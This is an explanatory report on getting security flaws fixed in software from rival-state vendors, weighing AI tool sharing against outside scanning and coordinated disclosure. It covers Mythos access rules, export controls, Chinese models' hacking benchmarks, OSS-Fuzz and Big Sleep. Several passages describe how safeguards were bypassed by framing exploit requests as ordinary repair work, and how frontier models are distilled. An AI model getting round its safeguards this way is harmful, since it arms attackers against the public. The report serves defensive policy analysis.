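# Scanning foreign software for flaws and notifying its vendors, compared with giving them the AI tools

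## Two ways to get flaws fixed in software from rival states

Companies in China, Russia and other countries that the United States treats as adversaries make software and devices that people use worldwide. Like all such products, theirs contain security flaws. AI models can now find such flaws in large numbers, but the American companies that build the strongest models keep them from Chinese and Russian firms. There are two obvious ways to get the flaws fixed. An AI developer could let the foreign company use the model to search its own products, or someone outside the company could search them and privately report any flaws to the company.

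### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. For example, if a program sets aside room for 100 characters but never checks how many arrive, someone who sends 300 can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with enough care, make the machine run their own commands. A patch is a correction to the program. Normally the vendor (the maker of the software) has to write it, and then every user has to install it, which many do late or never. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a commentary on the AI models of 2026, puts the usual lag at weeks to months. During this patch gap, machines without the update still have the flaw, and attackers can locate it by comparing the old version with the new one.

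Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's product therefore has to be careful about whom to tell. In the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and delays publication so that the vendor can fix the flaw first. The delay, or disclosure window, often lasts 90 days. The deadline matters as much as the privacy, because a vendor that knows the details will be published has a reason to hurry.

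A flaw can do the same harm wherever the vendor has its offices. A router from a Chinese company sits between a home or small business and the internet. An attacker who takes it over can redirect its traffic, attack the computers behind it, or use it as a relay to hide the source of an attack on someone else, who may never have bought anything Chinese. Libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, spread even further, so buying only from friendly countries does not reliably keep them out. If a Russian programmer publishes a library for unpacking compressed files and a German company builds it into a mail server, any flaw in the library is also in the mail server, and customers in Brazil have it on their machines without ever having heard of the library.

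A rival-state vendor is a maker of software or devices based in a country that the AI developer's government treats as an adversary. To a Chinese AI developer, for example, Microsoft is a rival-state vendor.

### How the choice arose

When finding flaws depended on skilled people, the question hardly came up, because every large country had such people. That changed on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security saw a larger change in Mythos's ability to exploit a flaw by itself, potentially within minutes or hours of finding it. Exploiting a flaw used to take experts a good deal of time, and attackers had historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered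 flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations instead, under the name Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Partners ran the model over their own code and soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That announcement, on June 2, extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. BT became the first British company to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.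 Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of unnamed Indian organisations also received access.

Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that criterion alone, many Chinese companies would qualify; the messaging app WeChat has more than a billion users. Yet the project had no Chinese members, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

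At a closed meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times first reported the exchange. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes the story, reporting that the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They grant that access might help Chinese institutions with defence, but want the subject kept off the agenda of US-China talks, and quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

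The refusal concerned a think tank, so it does not quite settle how Anthropic would answer a vendor that asked to check its own code, but the company's older rules leave little doubt. Its terms of service already barred use in certain regions, including China, and Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) targeted Chinese companies that had got round the ban through subsidiaries abroad. The stated reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. That argument applies to a router maker at least as well as to a think tank.

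Leaving these firms out harms their customers as well as the firms themselves. Just Security argues that Chinese and Russian companies will remain exposed when hackers get models of this class, unless they start buying software from the companies inside Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber, the similar programme run by the American developer OpenAI. A Chinese bank could perhaps change suppliers, but few people in Ohio or Nairobi will replace a working router because its maker lacks an AI model. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have a different worry, that Mythos could become an offensive weapon, and any American who offers to scan Chinese software will face that suspicion.

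### The export order of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), this was the first export control to target specific AI models.

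The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On the day of the order, Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix what was wrong with it. The government may have overreacted, but a foreign vendor would want the model for exactly this job, and a government that cut off all foreigners over it is unlikely to approve a Chinese applicant.

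The government eased its controls in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and international, and in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander described the model as open only to approved US users. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department also reserved the right to bring licensing back if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or circumstances change.

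### The access rules in December 2026

The current model of this class is Mythos 5.2, which is available only to organisations and individuals vetted through what Anthropic calls verification programmes. The obstacle is vetting rather than price, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists as starting at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the models on general sale have safeguards that block most security work, although the models will still review a customer's code and help to patch known problems. Security teams and independent researchers who need more than that have to apply to the programme, which has had three tiers since October 6.

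| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

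Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government. The programme's rules as of December 2, listed in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, name no countries. But applicants must use Claude through a paid plan or a linked cloud account and pass an identity check, and the programme does not lift the regional ban in the terms of service.

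Defense Access approval covers work on an organisation's own code as well as independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure within the programme's rules. A Dutch researcher with approval may therefore examine a Chinese router and report its flaws, but the router's manufacturer may not use the same model to find them. Glasswing partners have had similar freedom since May, when Anthropic changed their terms to let them share findings outside the project (Quartz, 2026). The rules thus already favour scanning and notification over giving vendors the tools, whether or not anyone designed them with rival-state vendors in mind.

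### A capability or a list

Tool sharing means letting a vendor use an AI model to find flaws in its own software. Outside scanning means that someone else searches the vendor's software with AI and reports the flaws to the vendor, without sharing the model.

A vendor that has the AI tool can scan each new version of its software. It can also use the tool to write patches and check code before release, as Anthropic says many Glasswing partners do with Mythos Preview. Sharing the tool need not mean handing over the model itself. Customers currently get an account, which Anthropic can monitor and close. But unless something prevents it, the account holder can also use the model to find flaws in other people's code.

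A list of flaws covers one product and goes out of date. The vendor can use it against other software only where that software contains the same flawed library. Losing the list is still dangerous, because until users install the patches, attackers could use a list of flaws in a popular router to break into its customers' networks.

Some arrangements are close to the line between outside scanning and tool sharing. Anthropic's programme allows a "managed service", in which a security firm runs the model for a customer. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output, and receives only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. This is outside scanning, even if the vendor asked for it and paid. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched on October 8 to give open-source projects regular free scans, is also outside scanning. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's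 code and suggests patches, is harder to classify. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to it in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). If the customer chooses what to scan, the arrangement belongs with tool sharing, because the customer has a capability, though a narrower one than open access to the model.

### Four tests

Four questions separate the two routes, and they do not all point the same way.

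The two routes differ in how much code they reach. A vendor has the source code of everything it wrote. An outsider can read open-source code, but for closed products it usually has only the binary, the machine-readable form in which the vendor ships the program. However, sharing the tool works only with vendors that want it and that the rules allow to receive it, while an outsider can scan a company's product without being asked.

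Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. A model's output is at first only a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that somebody still has to check. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. An outsider must reach someone at the company who reads the report, believes it and has the authority to act on it. A vendor that searches its own code at least does not have to be persuaded to read the report.

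The two approaches differ in who learns of the flaws early. With outside scanning, the scanner learns first and the vendor second, and either one's government may want to know too. China has rules that require such reporting. With tool sharing, the vendor finds the flaws itself, but the AI company may also hold a record of them. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so a Chinese vendor that used one would leave a record of its unpatched flaws with an American company.

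The recipient could misuse what it gets from either approach, but the risk is greater with tool sharing, because a model that can search a router maker's firmware (the software built into the device) for flaws can also search an American firewall's. The added risk depends on what the recipient can already do. If a Chinese vendor, or the state behind it, can get much the same results from a domestic model, an account with Anthropic adds little danger. If the American model is far ahead, the account adds a great deal, but the vendor also has more to gain from using it on its own code.

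## Giving foreign vendors the AI model

### How a vendor uses the model

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. It had earlier used older models to check risky parts of the code, but they raised too many false alarms. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, results improved once models worked inside a harness, a program that lets the model run code as well as read it. The model examines one file, identifies a possible flaw, writes an input that should trigger it and tries that input on a working copy of the browser. Possible flaws that the model cannot reproduce are dropped.

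Mozilla's engineers began with Claude Opus 4.6, a commercially available model, and watched it work so they could adjust its instructions. Then they ran many copies at once, each assigned to a single file. They still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw was, write and test a fix, and get it into a release. They built this whole process around Firefox's own tools. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap the model.

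Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla rates flaws mainly by the kind of crash they cause, so a high rating does not mean that anyone had a working attack. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423.

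Firefox is open source, so outsiders could read the same code, and earlier in the year Anthropic did. It sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla issued CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, for 22 of them. The other 90 or so concerned crashes and logic errors that did not affect security. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6, and Mozilla later used a better model. The rise from 22 to 271 could therefore be due to the better model, to moving the work inside Mozilla, or to both.

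Mozilla's knowledge of the design did help it learn from the model's failures. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the sealed-off process that handles web pages, several times by tampering with objects that the browser's more trusted code relies on. Mozilla had changed the design to prevent this. In the scan logs, its engineers saw the model try the same method many times and fail, so they knew the redesign worked. An outsider would probably have dismissed the failed attempts.

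Inside access should matter more for closed products. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Vendors can also use a model to write the fixes. Anthropic's researchers have worked on "patching agents", which write a fix and then check that it works. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's hosted scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Volunteers were slower to fix the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code.

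The next step is to scan each change before it ships, as Mozilla intends to do with new code entering Firefox. A flaw caught then never reaches users, so nobody has to disclose it and attackers have no patch gap to exploit.

A Chinese router maker with the same model might do much worse than Mozilla. Mozilla already had a security team and a large fuzzing system, which runs the browser on many altered inputs to make it fail. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A company with a few firmware engineers could end up with a long list of real flaws and nobody free to fix them.

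### Other uses of the same access

Mozilla's method doesn't require the code to be Mozilla's own, and a router maker with an account could also have the model build attacks. ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models do this, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that corrects it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attackers are in much the same position during a patch gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 percent of the possible steps towards full control.

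The recipient might also copy the model's skills through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say Chinese AI companies are doing this to leading American models. A router maker has no use for a copied model, but it could pass the answers to a company that wants one.

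A security account might be unusually valuable for distillation. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far worse than the leading American models at building attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. This is possibly because ordinary accounts on American models block most attack-building, which leaves few good examples to copy. If so, an account without those blocks would supply them.

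Finally, the vendor could lend or sell its access, or, as Anthropic fears, its government could demand it.

### Four degrees of access

How much a vendor could do with the model depends on what it receives. The AI developer could give the vendor the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or let it use the model through an account, with or without monitoring. The narrowest option is a hosted service that scans only code the vendor has shown to be its own.

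| Form of access | Risks it removes | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The AI developer learning of the vendor's flaws | All misuse, permanently |
| Open account | Permanent loss of control, because the developer can close the account | Searching other people's code, building attacks, distillation, passing on access |
| Monitored account | Obvious attack-building and bulk copying of answers, if the developer spots them | Misuse that resembles normal security work; the developer may see the flaws |
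| Hosted scan of the vendor's own code | Free choice of target, building attacks on request, most distillation | Flaws in shared libraries, false claims of ownership; the developer sees the source code and the flaws |

A vendor that cares about secrecy would prefer to receive the model's weights, because it could run the model on its own machines and nobody else would learn of its unpatched flaws. Giving out the weights is the worst choice for the AI developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once they hold the weights. Users can also often easily remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

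Even when a vendor's account is monitored, it is hard to tell whose code the vendor is working on. Checking a router's login page for flaws looks the same whoever made the router. Safeguards that react to stated intentions do not help much here. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why. American safeguards are stronger, but the method that got past Fable 5's safeguards in June was also to ask for what looked like ordinary repair work.

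The hosted service avoids this problem by setting the target in advance. The vendor submits its source code and gets back a list of confirmed flaws with suggested patches, without prompting the model. The vendor could prove ownership by signing the submission with the key it uses to sign device updates, or by showing that the code compiles into firmware it already sells. It could submit code for every release, including products not yet on the market. Claude Security and the managed services that Anthropic permits already work somewhat like this, though not for companies in China.

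Flaws in shared libraries would still be a problem, because a vendor could use a report of one to attack every other product that contains the library. The service could tell the library's maintainers first and withhold the finding from the vendor until a patch exists.

The larger obstacle may be on the vendor's side. The vendor would have to send its complete source code to an American company, which would then know every flaw the scan found. It would also get a weaker product than Mozilla had. Mozilla reports that a harness may carry over between projects, but the process around it, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes, has to suit each project's code.

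### What Chinese models can already do

People often argue that this caution achieves little because Chinese vendors have comparable models at home. Sivesind (2026) made this case in *Alert* in July, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's weights and run it privately, with no log of what they do and no company able to switch it off. Sivesind concluded that American restrictions had failed their first serious test, and that they kept tools from defenders while attackers had a substitute.

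The evidence for GLM-5.2 was thinner. Sivesind's main figure comes from the security company Semgrep, which tested how well models detect one kind of flaw, where a website lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32 to 37 percent. That is a respectable result on a narrow task, but the comparison was not with Mythos. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 got less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

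| Model | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |

The argument became much stronger in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the ExploitBench score in the table, which is more than double its predecessor's. The three-point gap with Mythos Preview is approximate because CAISI used its own version of the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and the newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8.

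Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were released. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April.

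Other measurements show a larger gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it is closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview.

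AISI had put the lag of GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that require one skill, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cost is no obstacle to using such models. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, on tasks that both solved reliably.

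Chinese companies also have tools that are not open. In June the Beijing security company 360 launched Tulongfeng, a system for finding flaws that it says rivals Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). The company said that China "cannot afford to wait" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”, and Yitianzhen*).

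### Sharing and withholding after GLM-5.3

Chinese models this good weaken both the case for sharing and the case for withholding. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, a Chinese or Russian router maker can already run it on its own source code, using its own machines, without telling an American company anything.

Mozilla's experience suggests how much that could help them. Using Opus 4.6, it found what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws, and it fixed 60 to 70 security flaws a month in February and March, before the large jump in April. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Similar scores do not guarantee similar results on real firmware, but if a vendor has found nothing with the models it can already get, a shortage of engineers is probably a bigger obstacle than not having Mythos.

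The remaining gap between Chinese and American models also seems to be in skills more useful for attack than defence. The best Chinese model has caught up on CyberGym, which measures finding flaws, but is further behind in Irregular's tests of long attacks. A vendor checking its own code mainly needs to find flaws, so an open account would add rather little to its defence and more to its ability to attack others. This is a good reason to refuse an open account, though it depends on CyberGym being a fair guide. The benchmark uses known flaws, and a model that does well on those may still miss the subtle ones that the strongest American models find.

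A better argument for sharing rests on timing. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. Its members had about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Chinese vendors that weren't Z.ai's partners got GLM-5.3 at the same time as criminals did. Each new American model that finds deeper flaws will put these vendors and their customers abroad in the same position again.

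Beijing could create a head start of its own. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects that after a sudden jump in AI ability, the government would secure ministries and critical infrastructure first, then large companies, before any general release. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks the power grid and the oil companies would be among the first. Makers of cheap cameras sold overseas would presumably come late. The discussion also covers a Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with technology companies about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Such limits would leave Russian vendors worse off than they are now.

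People disagree about how much harm withholding has prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible damage. After he made that argument, a wave of critical flaws came to light, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. He also cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The wave is weak evidence either way, because the number of known flaws also rises when defenders find and report more of them.

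MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the two countries to cooperate, accept that giving vendors access would have a defensive benefit, but they still rule it out because of politics in Washington. They do not consider a hosted scan separately. Such a scan would be easier to defend than giving the vendor an account, since the vendor would get no model to misuse. But now that GLM-5.3 is available, a Chinese vendor has less reason to accept the terms.

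They do want officials and technical experts from both countries to exchange methods for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, with neither side asking for concessions in return. Some of the know-how vendors need is already public. Mozilla has described its process, and Cisco has published the specification for a system like the one it uses to check its own code. A Chinese vendor could follow both using a Chinese model, without needing anyone to approve an account.

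## How outsiders scan open-source code

Because open-source code is public, anyone can download the source of a Russian compression program or a Chinese operating system and look for flaws in it. Several American companies now scan open-source projects on a large scale, and some of these companies need much more help from the maintainers than others.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, the oldest of these services, since 2016. It relies on fuzzing, a method used on Firefox long before Mozilla had Mythos Preview.

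A fuzzer needs a program to run, and a library can't run by itself, so someone has to write a small test program that passes a block of data to the library. For an image library, it might pass the data to the function that opens JPEG files. According to Google's documentation, either a maintainer or an outside volunteer can write these test programs. Once Google accepts the project, the developer submits instructions for building it. OSS-Fuzz then passes the finished programs to ClusterFuzz, a system that runs fuzzers on many machines at once.

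The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as ordinary JPEG files, and makes small random changes to them. It records which parts of the code each altered file reaches. If a file reaches code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the inputs gradually reach deeper into the library.

Many flaws would still go unnoticed, because a program that writes one byte too many into memory often keeps running normally. OSS-Fuzz therefore builds the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory.

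One mistake can cause thousands of failures, so ClusterFuzz tries to merge the duplicates. It also trims the input to the smallest version that still causes the failure, and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the mistake. Then it files a private report and copies in the project's owners. After a developer fixes the flaw, ClusterFuzz checks the fix and closes the report. Google makes the report public at that point, or after 90 days if there is still no fix. Google's *Bug disclosure guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the maintainers have already scheduled a patch.

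Google's own *OSS-Fuzz* page reports that, as of May 2025, the service had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* counts more than 1,300 projects, none of which pay for the service. Closed-source products do not qualify, but their makers can run ClusterFuzz themselves.

### Test programs written by AI

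A fuzzer reaches only the parts of a library that someone has written a test program for. In August 2023 Google started using language models to write these programs. According to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the model drafts a test program, fixes any compilation errors, runs it briefly and repairs obvious mistakes. After a longer run, it sorts through the failures to find their causes. The models could do only the first two steps in 2023 but could do all of them by late 2024.

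The new test programs reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C or C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The programs also revealed 26 new flaws. That is few compared with the 13,000, but OSS-Fuzz had already run for hundreds of thousands of hours on these projects and had presumably found the easy flaws.

One of the 26 flaws was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and a fix came out on October 16. Another was in cJSON, a small library for reading data. A human-written test program already covered the function containing that flaw, but a fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a flaw that appears only under certain settings.

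The human-written test programs also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain, a research project on automated fuzzing, audited 586 test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses and submitted 53 corrections. It then generated 472 new programs for 58 libraries connected with the Chrome browser, which led to 30 reported flaws.

Since July 2026, some OSS-Fuzz reports have come with a patch. An AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause of memory errors in C and C++ projects, writes a fix and tests it (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). For now, Google engineers review each patch. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

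### From Naptime to Big Sleep

In OSS-Fuzz, AI writes the test program, but a fuzzer searches for flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, wanted a model that could do the search too.

In their first attempt, Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave the model much the same tools as a human researcher has. It could look up any function and see where else the program used it, write short scripts to prepare inputs, and run the program in a debugger, which can pause a program to show what it is doing. When the model reported success, separate software checked whether the program had crashed, so a plausible explanation of a flaw that did not exist would fail.

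Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of exercises from Meta. In the original test, a model saw a program's source code and had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the exercises about buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Without Naptime, it scored only 0.12 with ten attempts, so repeated guessing does not explain the improvement. However, the exercises were short artificial programs that always contained a flaw. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed to get much better before they could help with everyday research.

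Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024 Google Project Zero (2024) tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team used variant analysis, which starts from a known mistake and looks for others like it. They gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and the developers' description of it, and told it to look for related problems that remained.

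In the run that succeeded, the agent's first test failed because it needed a component that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent found a substitute and wrote another test, which crashed the program, though the cause was slightly different from the problem it had been investigating. The agent's explanations were vague until the crash and accurate afterwards. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

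Fuzzers had missed this flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz's test program did not include the part of SQLite that contained it, and another test program used an older version of the code. Project Zero therefore ran a fuzzer on the same program it had given the agent, but the fuzzer did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The comparison was unfair because this fuzzer was general-purpose, and random changes make most database commands meaningless. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably still find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep.

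*A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reports that information from Google's threat intelligence staff led Big Sleep to the second SQLite flaw, which was known only to attackers, who seemed about to use it. SQLite's developers patched it in late June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw. The agent had help, however, and few outside scanners have an intelligence team to tell them where to look.

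In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws it had publicly reported from its AI agent Big Sleep. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which edits images, among the affected software. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* also lists printer software and the database Redis. According to *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025), the agent found and reproduced the flaws without help, and a person then verified them.

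### How an agent differs from a fuzzer

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives a newer count, comparing Big Sleep with a fuzzer called Fuzzilli on V8, the part of Chrome that ExploitBench also uses. Fuzzilli is a much stronger competitor than the fuzzer in the SQLite trial because its developers designed it for this kind of software. It runs continuously, while Big Sleep runs once a day, reads the latest code changes and writes a test to demonstrate any flaw it finds.

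From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Groß therefore counted only security flaws that led to a fix, excluding duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. He counted 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli, or roughly one report in ten from each.

Only 25 percent of the flaws in the bug tracker were found by both tools. This count tends to understate the overlap, since a flaw that one tool finds first may be gone before the other gets to it. In separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023, Groß put the overlap at about 60 percent. Even by that estimate, a project that used only one of the tools would miss many flaws.

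A fuzzer tries enormous numbers of inputs without regard to the program's purpose, so it can find combinations that nobody would think of. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes fuzzing as especially effective where a bug depends on interactions between distant parts of Chrome. An agent reads the code, forms a guess and runs a few tests. It can therefore find mistakes that never cause a crash, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, but without a crash its findings are harder to confirm. Kilian and Ingram warn that scanners of this kind often produce many false alarms, while OSS-Fuzz produces almost none. They add that most projects could not afford to scan a large body of code continuously with the best models.

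Human review has also changed. On V8, ClusterFuzz does the basic sorting of Big Sleep's crashes and files the reports, so the first person to study one may be the engineer who has to fix it. That is reasonable inside Google, which pays for both the scan and the engineer's time. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings would have more reason to object to receiving 441 reports of which 45 mattered.

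### Anthropic's programme and Patch the Planet

Anthropic can scan a project without the maintainer's agreement. As Anthropic (2026) explains on its disclosure dashboard, Claude models first produce a list of candidate findings. Six outside security firms then work through the list, starting with the most serious findings. They try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers who ask for unchecked results.

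The maintainer only has to be reachable and willing to read the report, so Anthropic can cover many projects. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, including many that a fuzzer would probably miss. In the messaging program Rocket.Chat, for example, Claude found a way to bypass the login that gave an intruder administrator privileges.

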